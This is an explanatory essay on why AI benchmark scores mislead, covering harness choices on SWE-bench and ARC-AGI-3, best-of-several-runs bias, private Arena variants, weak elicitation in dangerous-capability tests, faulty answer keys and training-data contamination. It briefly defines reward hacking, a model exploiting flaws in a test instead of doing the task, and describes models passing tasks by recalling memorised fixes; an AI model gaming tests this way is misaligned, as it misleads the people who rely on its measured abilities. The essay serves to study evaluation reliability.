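| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's harness) | 57.6% (Agentless) | 24.6 |

For o1 and DeepSeek R1-0528, the developer reported the higher score and an outsider measured the lower one, so the harness may not account for the whole difference. But changing the harness also had large effects on later models. According to Epoch AI, it moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points, more than it moved GPT-5's.

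A model may score differently on the same test because it uses some harnesses' tools better than others. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to use the tools in Epoch AI's harness correctly, which ended the attempt. They also think developers train their models to work better with some harnesses than others. A model can be good at fixing bugs but bad at using an unfamiliar editing tool, and a fixed procedure would hide its trouble with the tool. Cuadron suspected that OpenAI's rigid procedure favours models that have memorised solutions, which is also possible, but difficulty with tools is a simpler explanation.

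OpenAI's score for o1 may well have been accurate with Agentless, but it was a poor guide to how o1 would do when it had to plan the repair itself, which was the ability that interested Cuadron.

A better harness can now raise scores on this benchmark much less than before. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, both with the simple Mini-SWE-agent harness. Even a perfect harness could add only 3 points to Opus 5's score. These results date from September 2026. Faults in the benchmark's questions make such high scores hard to interpret.

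The computer environment usually affects scores less than the harness does, but it can make correct answers fail. On the original SWE-bench, the operating system or Python version could cause this, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Evaluators also leave out problems that don't run properly on their machines. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the 500 problems. If a model solves 70% of those, its score on the full set could be from 67.8% to 71.0%, depending on the other 16. Epoch AI also made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so even two scores from the same evaluator may not be comparable.

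### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest evidence about harnesses comes from September 2026, when ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. The benchmark is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with humans, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

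A model plays by answering a long series of requests. For each one, it receives the state of the game, reasons about it in text that the developer keeps hidden, and chooses an action. The two harnesses differ in what remains available to the model at the next request.

The Standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after every action. The model can still see a record of its earlier moves and any notes it wrote. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the official harness at the time dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If the model works out that pressing one tile rotates a bridge but doesn't write this down, it has to work it out again.

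The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the full history with a summary, a process called compaction, so the model can continue.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores and costs on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference (points) |
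|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort changes Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness, from 17.5% to 62.7%, but by only about 3 points in the Provider Adapter. One reason for the difference is that a model already scoring 97% has almost no room to improve. Another is probably that extra thinking helps most when the model has to work out the game again on every turn.

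The harness affected Astra's score more than the whole range of effort settings did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast in the Provider Adapter.

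Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model with no hidden reasoning writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps. This is only a guess, and the difference could also be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. Repeating these tests would be expensive because the twelve runs cost about $360,000 at list prices.

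The scores come from single runs, which is also a reason not to read much into the differences within the Provider Adapter column. The well-known 99.9% is the highest of six scores, the lowest of which is 96.7%. The harness effect, however, is too large and too consistent to plausibly be due to chance.

In July 2026, OpenAI also found a gap when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and turned on compaction. The second setup also used about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI's main comparison changed both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

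Similar settings have mattered less on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported gains of at most 3% on that test from using its newer programming interface, the Responses API, which can keep a model's reasoning between requests. A model repairing software can reread the code and rerun the tests. Losing its reasoning is probably more damaging in a game without instructions, where much of what the model has learned may exist only in that reasoning.

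### Why 99.9% against 7.8% was misleading

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's harness with two settings changed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had repeated the comparison without this caveat in its launch coverage.

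The scores compared in the table therefore differ in both model and harness. With the Standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%, which accounts for 55 points of the 92-point gap. The other 37 points are the difference between Astra's best scores in the two harnesses.

A fair comparison in the Provider Adapter would need Sol's score on the same games. The closest available score is the 38.3% from July, but that was on the public games, which differ in difficulty from the semi-private ones. If Sol did about as well on the semi-private games, Astra's lead would be roughly 60 points. Astra is much better than Sol at these games under any reasonable comparison, but the launch table made the improvement look about 50% larger than it probably was.

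OpenAI's July result led to a similar mistake in the other direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the official leaderboard. The two scores came from different harnesses and different sets of games, so they can't show which model is better.

### Which score belongs to the model?

The main argument for the Standard harness is that if every developer uses its own setup, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or better software around it. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives the same reason for testing every model in one harness. ARC Prize adds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep.

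There is also good evidence that custom harnesses can make a model look more capable than it is. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Much of the skill in the first result evidently came from the people who built the harness. TNW reports that Opus 5, which has an official score of 30.2%, later cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. If a rival model can do that with the right harness, Astra's 99.9% is weak evidence that Astra is the better model.

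However, the features in the Provider Adapter weren't built for these games. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and uses the same features in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Any developer who pays for the programming interface can turn them on. A customer may learn little about the product from a test that removes them.

The comparison with people also supports letting a model keep its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize tries to give humans and models the same test, and human players don't forget their plans after each move. The comparison doesn't support giving the model a tool for writing and running code, because the human players didn't have one.

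François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made a similar distinction when he replied to OpenAI in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all users of the interface. He granted that allowing these settings could make comparisons between providers less equal, but thought this acceptable if evaluators clearly reported the settings and the cost.

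Testing models with the same harness can still be unfair. Part of the July dispute was about whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, OpenAI's model had less help than Claude, even though the harness was nominally the same. A minimal interface will lower scores most for models trained to rely on the missing features.

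On balance, 99.9% is the better measure of whether Astra can solve these games, because the settings are general and customers can use them. But customers who connect Astra to software that discards its reasoning may get results closer to those in the Standard column.

The 62.7% score is the safer number for comparing Astra with another model, since the other scores on the official leaderboard came from the same kind of test. But it measures both how well a model learns new games and how well it handles limited memory, and models may differ in both. The software developer Simon Willison made a related point about a coding leaderboard that gives every model the same instructions. Using the same instructions is important for a fair comparison, but it doesn't measure the quality of each developer's own harness.

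ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score, with the harness clearly labelled. This will help readers compare developers only if ARC Prize also runs rival models with their own providers' features. Otherwise readers will keep comparing one company's best configuration with another's minimal one.

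## How can choosing what to run and report change the result?

A developer usually produces many more scores than it publishes. It may try several harnesses and effort levels, run the same test repeatedly, and evaluate dozens of versions of a model before it releases one. If it publishes only the best results, it can exaggerate the model's ability even though every number is accurate.

Tests are the easiest thing for a developer to choose. Two equally good models would each lead on about ten of 20 benchmarks, so either developer could report only the ones its model won. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) collects several early examples. For instance, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.

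Developers also choose the test settings and which rival models to compare against. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when OpenAI prompted it to reason step by step, but the rival scores in the announcement came from tests without that prompt. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. Anthropic had compared Opus with the original GPT-4's scores from March 2023. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the tests for which both had scores.

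OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra included some benchmarks on which Astra scored lower than a competing model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, OpenAI listed Astra at 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. But according to a note under the table, each score is the maximum at any effort level, and taking a maximum also biases scores upward.

### Why the best of several runs is too high

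Suppose a model's true score is 80%, and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. One run is as likely to be too low as too high. The better of two scores equals their average plus half the difference between them. The average is unbiased, but the difference can't be negative, so the better score tends to overstate the true one.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two runs are 2σ/√π apart on average. The expected excess of the better one is half of that:

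σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ,

or 1.1 points in this example.

The best of several runs falls below some score *x* only if all of them do. If a single run falls below *x* with probability F(*x*), the best of *n* independent runs does so with probability F(*x*)ⁿ. For ten runs, this probability is one half when F(*x*) = 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933. That score is 1.5 standard deviations above the true score, so the best of ten runs has an even chance of being at least 3.0 points too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, too high.

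| Number of equally good runs | Expected excess of the best run | With σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 5.0 |

Reporting the best of ten runs instead of a single run raises the score by 3.1 points, and reporting the best of 100 raises it by only another 1.9. A developer that averaged its ten runs would remove this bias without doing any more runs, and the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

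When the options differ in quality, part of the gain from picking the best one is real. More reasoning effort often helps, for example, so much of the gain from reporting the best effort level may be real. When the options are nearly equal, more of the gain comes from luck, and that part tends to disappear when someone else reruns the winning setup. An average excess of about one point, as seen in developers' GPQA Diamond scores, would result if each developer published the better of two runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, but there is no evidence that they did.

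### How the bias grows with the search

Teams that build on language models often tune a system on benchmark questions. They try many instructions, worked examples or program configurations, keep the one that scores highest, and report its score on the same questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting inflation of the score the winner's curse.

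Researchers measured the effect of reporting only the best score in a simulation with 500 questions, where every configuration of two systems had the same true score of about 59.6%. They always reported system B's best score from three configurations, while for system A they varied the number of configurations from three to 50 and reported the best score.

| Configurations A tried | Excess in A's score (points) | How often A beat B |
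|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94.0% |

The excess is close to what the formula predicts. One configuration's score on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points, which would give an excess of 1.9 points for three independent configurations and 4.9 for 50. The simulated numbers are somewhat lower because all the configurations answered the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers every score together, so it doesn't put any one configuration further ahead of the others.

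The effect on rankings is more worrying. When A tried 50 configurations and B tried three, A's excess was only 2.5 points larger than B's, yet A won 94% of the time. Both systems answered the same questions, so little other chance variation could obscure A's advantage. When each system had its own random questions, the system that tried more configurations still won 71% to 88% of the time.

The paper's proposed correction, SIREN, separates choosing from measuring. It keeps the shortlist from tuning fixed and randomly splits a set of questions that the tuning didn't use into two parts. Scores on the first part determine each configuration's weight, and the weighted score on the second part is the result. SIREN averages this over several random splits (ten in the main experiments) and calculates a confidence interval that allows for both the choice of configurations and the limited number of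 questions. In the simulation, its average error stayed within 0.4 points however many configurations A had tried.

SIREN also never ranked either of the two equal systems above the other, but the comparison with the ordinary method favored SIREN. It required the two confidence intervals not to overlap, whereas the ordinary method simply chose the system with the higher score. Such a strict rule would also miss many real differences.

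The effect in real models is much smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, and the winning configuration's reported score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Most of this gap probably comes from how SIREN calculates the reference value, not from luck. SIREN's default weights barely favour better configurations, since one that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The reference value is therefore close to an average over the shortlist, and any configuration that is truly better than average should exceed it.

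When the paper compared each method with its own target on fresh questions, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. The winner's curse was apparently small in those experiments, perhaps because the configurations differed in real quality. A developer that wants to know how well its winning configuration works could more simply choose it on one set of questions and report its score on another. That score would be less precise, because halving the number of questions raises the standard error by about 41%.

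### The scores that changed during the Astra launch

Readers of an announcement rarely learn how many runs produced a score or which scores the developer replaced. The Astra launch was an exception because archived snapshots showed Claude Fable 5.1's score changing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found several other revisions in the snapshots.

OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back with different numbers. It first told Fortune that a bug had caused the withdrawal, and then said the cause was an internet outage. Finally it said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the benchmark scores. This table shows the main changes, with the last column taken from a later version of the page.

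| Score | First version | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploits for recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
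| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Some of these changes made Astra look better, especially the halved hallucination rate and the lower mathematics scores for its rivals. Others made its lead look smaller. OpenAI raised both Claude models' scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and temporarily doubled its own older model's score on exploits. Five of the seven changes later disappeared, and the two that lasted both favoured Anthropic. A coding score for Astra also rose from 57.7% to 57.9%.

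OpenAI told Fortune that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and send them to a central team, so last-minute mix-ups are fairly plausible.

Noise alone doesn't easily explain Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points. Most of the FrontierMath percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 41. On that basis, the model went from 36 correct answers to 32, which is a possible but large difference between two honest runs. According to Forlini, OpenAI usually copies rivals' scores from public leaderboards, so it may have switched to a different source or setting. It tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, though, according to a footnote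 on the launch page.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two AI researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They told Fortune that a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly, and that this is "better for their marketing". They also pointed out that Astra's system card, the technical document that should explain the evaluations, gave almost no details about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

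Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the revisions. He said the model version, its computing limits, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the final days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in an assessment when they revise its score. Conflicting numbers can also come from evaluators that aren't selling the model. TNW noticed that ARC Prize's François Chollet gave Astra's Standard-harness score on ARC-AGI-3 as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%.

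The reversals seem more like hurried corrections than an attempt to flatter Astra, because a developer picking favourable numbers would have kept those numbers. But selection would mostly happen before the first version went online, and no archive would contain the runs that were left out. Chen's proposal would make revisions easier to interpret, but publishing the number of runs behind each score would do more to reveal selection.

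### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by *R* points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*R*/400))

of their contests. A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

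In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the Arena and published only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Several of the paper's contributors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

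How much a developer gains this way is disputed, and the paper's simulation doesn't settle it. The gain is about 100 points for ten variants in the paper's summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Since trying more variants can't reduce the expected gain, the two numbers can't both describe the same setup. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

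Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment. They submitted the same small Cohere model twice without telling LMArena, and the two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so LMArena is right that a 17-point gap is unremarkable. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher rating benefits from that noise.

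LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points for each rating. According to the table of expected excesses, the highest rating among 27 equally good variants would then be about 10 points too high. With the larger standard error in Cohere's experiment, the excess would be about 22 points. Both rough estimates are far below 100 points, but a gap of 17 points spanned four places on the leaderboard.

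LMArena's second defence is that the bias shrinks as new votes come in. This is true if the new votes play no part in choosing the variant. If 3,000 test votes produce an excess of 11 points, another 3,000 votes should roughly halve it. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the rating as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. By the same arithmetic, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about 60% of the excess. Discarding the test votes would remove all of it. Singh and colleagues wanted stronger rules, including a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and permanent publication of every result.

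The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic groups and concluded that only certain developers knew they could submit several. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

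Collecting new votes can't remove the advantage a developer gains by finding a variant that voters really do prefer. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger Cohere model, which were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena considers it good for the Arena to help a developer find its best model. That is reasonable if the developer sells that same model and visitors' votes reflect what customers need.

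Neither condition clearly held for Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on the Arena, and users who tried it couldn't see why. A likely reason, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the version on the Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to users. This seems to conflict with LMArena's statement that it has always published results only for publicly available models.

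Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results. His seniority at Meta makes this strong support for the critics, but "fudged" doesn't establish which scores he meant or how Meta had changed them. Even if nobody intended to deceive, Maverick's second place was a poor guide for customers using a different version.

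### When a low score is convenient

In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score because a high one could oblige it to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. One working attack proves that a model can carry out that attack, but a failed attempt may only mean that the evaluator used a poor harness or gave up too early.

Choices in the analysis can also hide an effect. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. It divided the task into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. With access to the model, experts did better at all five stages and students at three. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests, applied a correction that made the requirement for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. According to Chan, the combined improvement across the stages was statistically significant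 for experts.

The correction is a standard protection against false alarms, but it can miss small effects that all point the same way. Suppose each of the five stages shows an improvement of 1.2 standard errors. No stage is close to significant alone, but if the errors are independent, the summed improvement is 1.2 × √5 = 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the usual 5% level. The real stages share participants, so their errors are probably correlated, which would weaken the combined evidence. Choosing the combined test after seeing the results would also be a form of selection. Even so, Chan's analysis seems closer to the safety question, since an attacker has to complete the whole task.

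Weak elicitation can have much larger effects. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier got 0.51 for the same model on the same part. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. After Meta reported on its models' hacking abilities, outside researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the result on one set from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests weren't good grounds for saying so. Critics picked these cases because the results looked bad, so the cases can't show how common weak elicitation was.

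The number of attempts allowed per task can also change the score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is different from publishing the best of several overall scores. For some dangers, counting any success is the right measure, even though it is more generous, because an attacker who can recognise a working exploit benefits from every attempt.

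How much extra attempts raise a score depends on why the model fails. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success on every task, Sol would have solved 96% within four, so it evidently kept failing at the same tasks. Astra rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so trying again fixed most of its first-attempt failures.

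A broader criticism of the companies' 2025 safety reports is that they mostly didn't support their conclusions, even when the scores were right, so readers couldn't judge whether the conclusions were correct. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests, but the company concluded that the model fell short of its high-risk threshold without explaining what result would have crossed it. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic referred to thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

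Anthropic had a reasonable argument for at least some of its tests. It treated certain hacking challenges as tests of necessary skills, so a model that failed them would be unlikely to carry out a serious attack or give an expert much help. The argument holds only if the model still fails after testers have tried hard to elicit those skills, and it no longer applies once models begin to pass.

By 2026, OpenAI had addressed part of the criticism. It ran Astra on its main hacking tests without the safeguards that protect the public product, so refusals were less likely to lower the scores. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Experts also found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run their own code in well-protected browsers. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. Weak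 elicitation can't undermine that conclusion, because better elicitation would only have made the model look more capable. It is still a concern when a company concludes that a model is below a threshold, and the gaps Reuel and Hardy found in Astra's system card suggest that outsiders still can't always check for it.

The right score to report can depend on the question, as with the revised exploit score for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told Fortune that it was considering changing the score from 11.5% back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The 5.5% score is fairer for a customer comparing Sol with Astra, but the 11.5% score, which is no longer in the table, is more useful for judging how dangerous Sol could be if OpenAI's staff or a thief ran it at full strength.

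## Can a score be reproduced and still be wrong?

If a test's answer key contains a mistake, every laboratory that uses the key will mark the same correct answers wrong. Reproducing a score can expose a lucky run or a badly configured harness, but not an error that is the same in every run.

Faulty questions can make a reproducible score too high or too low. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates the score. So does reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the test or its scoring instead of doing the task.

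### Tests that reject correct fixes

In SWE-bench Verified, a model's bug fix has to pass tests the model can't see. The programmers who originally repaired the bug wrote those tests for their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them.

OpenAI tried to remove such problems when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how much those engineers missed. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. Another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

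At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 problems, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One test looks for a function with a particular name, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 26 problems, the tests checked behaviour beyond the reported bug. For example, one bug report describes a single mathematical error, but the tests also check two others that the programmers had fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had other faults.

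The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set. The other 362 problems could have tests so weak that a wrong fix passes, and an audit that starts from failures is unlikely to find them. The audit is therefore good evidence that faulty tests lowered scores, but it can't show the net effect of all the benchmark's faults.

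In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and described the results in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents ran each flagged task's tests and inspected the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

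The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The two counts aren't fully independent, because both started from the same filter and the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. The true number could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed.

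OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, and neither audit included a check by an organisation without that commercial interest. But the July audit led OpenAI to withdraw a recommendation it had made only five months earlier, which makes it less likely that the company exaggerated the faults.

Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores. The engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let an incomplete fix pass, a fault they found in 9.4% of the benchmark. The agents found it in only 4.1%. It is easy to miss because people have little reason to check when a model passes.

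How far the broken tasks distort a score depends on how often the model passes them. Suppose a share *q* of the tasks is broken, and the model passes a share *a* of the sound tasks and a share *b* of the broken ones. Its score is then

*s* = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

By the engineers' count, 34.1% of the tasks are broken (*q* = 0.341). A model could then score 80.3% by passing every sound task and 42% of the broken ones, or by passing every broken task and only 70% of the sound ones. Rerunning the benchmark would give 80.3% in both cases.

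### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath had an even larger share of faulty problems, although its answers are exact mathematical objects and expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, a review with help from AI models flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these numbers:

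| Part | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The estimated error rate rose from 5% to 42%. One likely reason is that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so the early reviewers may have checked the given solution instead of working out the answer themselves.

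Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The formula predicts this if hardly any model gave the wrong answer that the key listed as correct. When *b* is zero, the faulty key shrinks every score by the same factor, which narrows the gaps between models but keeps their order.

The shrinkage makes old and new scores very hard to compare. If no model could pass a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old Tiers 1–3 was 57%, and a model that scored 50% had solved about 87% of the sound problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version. A reader who compared that with an older model's 50% could mistake the difference for a large gain in mathematical ability. This is the extreme case, because models could probably still pass some of the faulty problems, but a careful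 comparison still requires rerunning the older model on the corrected problems. Outsiders can't easily check the corrections because Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems.

### Answers in the training data

A model that failed all 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in September, so it passed at least 67 of them, assuming the score covers all 500 problems. Some of the 82 were probably very difficult rather than impossible, because a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. But a model can also pass by reproducing the original fix from its training data, and a second laboratory would get the same result because it would be testing the same model.

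OpenAI first noticed signs of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting that the bug report didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting's name from a later release of the software. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, while the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Memory may not explain all 31 successes, but it could plausibly raise a score by as much as those six months of progress did.

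The traditional way to look for contamination is an overlap search, in which a developer searches the training data for long runs of words, perhaps 13 in a row, that also appear in a test question. The developer can then remove the matches or compare the model's scores on matched and unmatched questions.

An overlap search of the training data misses translations and paraphrases. Release notes may describe a software fix using few of the same words as the bug report, so GPT-5.2 could have learned about the unstated setting from a page that the search wouldn't flag. Outsiders usually can't run the search because developers keep their training data secret.

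Testing a model on questions newer than its training data avoids both problems. If the data ends in January, questions from a March contest can't be in it. A lower score on the March questions than on older ones suggests that memory helped with the older ones.

However, the new contest may simply be harder, and it may have too few questions to show a real difference. On 30 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 7.3 points, so a ten-point drop could easily be chance. Keeping questions secret doesn't make up for having too few of them, as GPT-5.4 Pro's inconclusive results on FrontierMath's held-out problems showed. New questions can also closely resemble old ones, and they stop being new once a developer trains its next model.

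OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination by trying to get models to reveal what they had memorized. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, then prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5's own prompts had revealed too much.

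All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the description and the fix when given only a problem's identification number.

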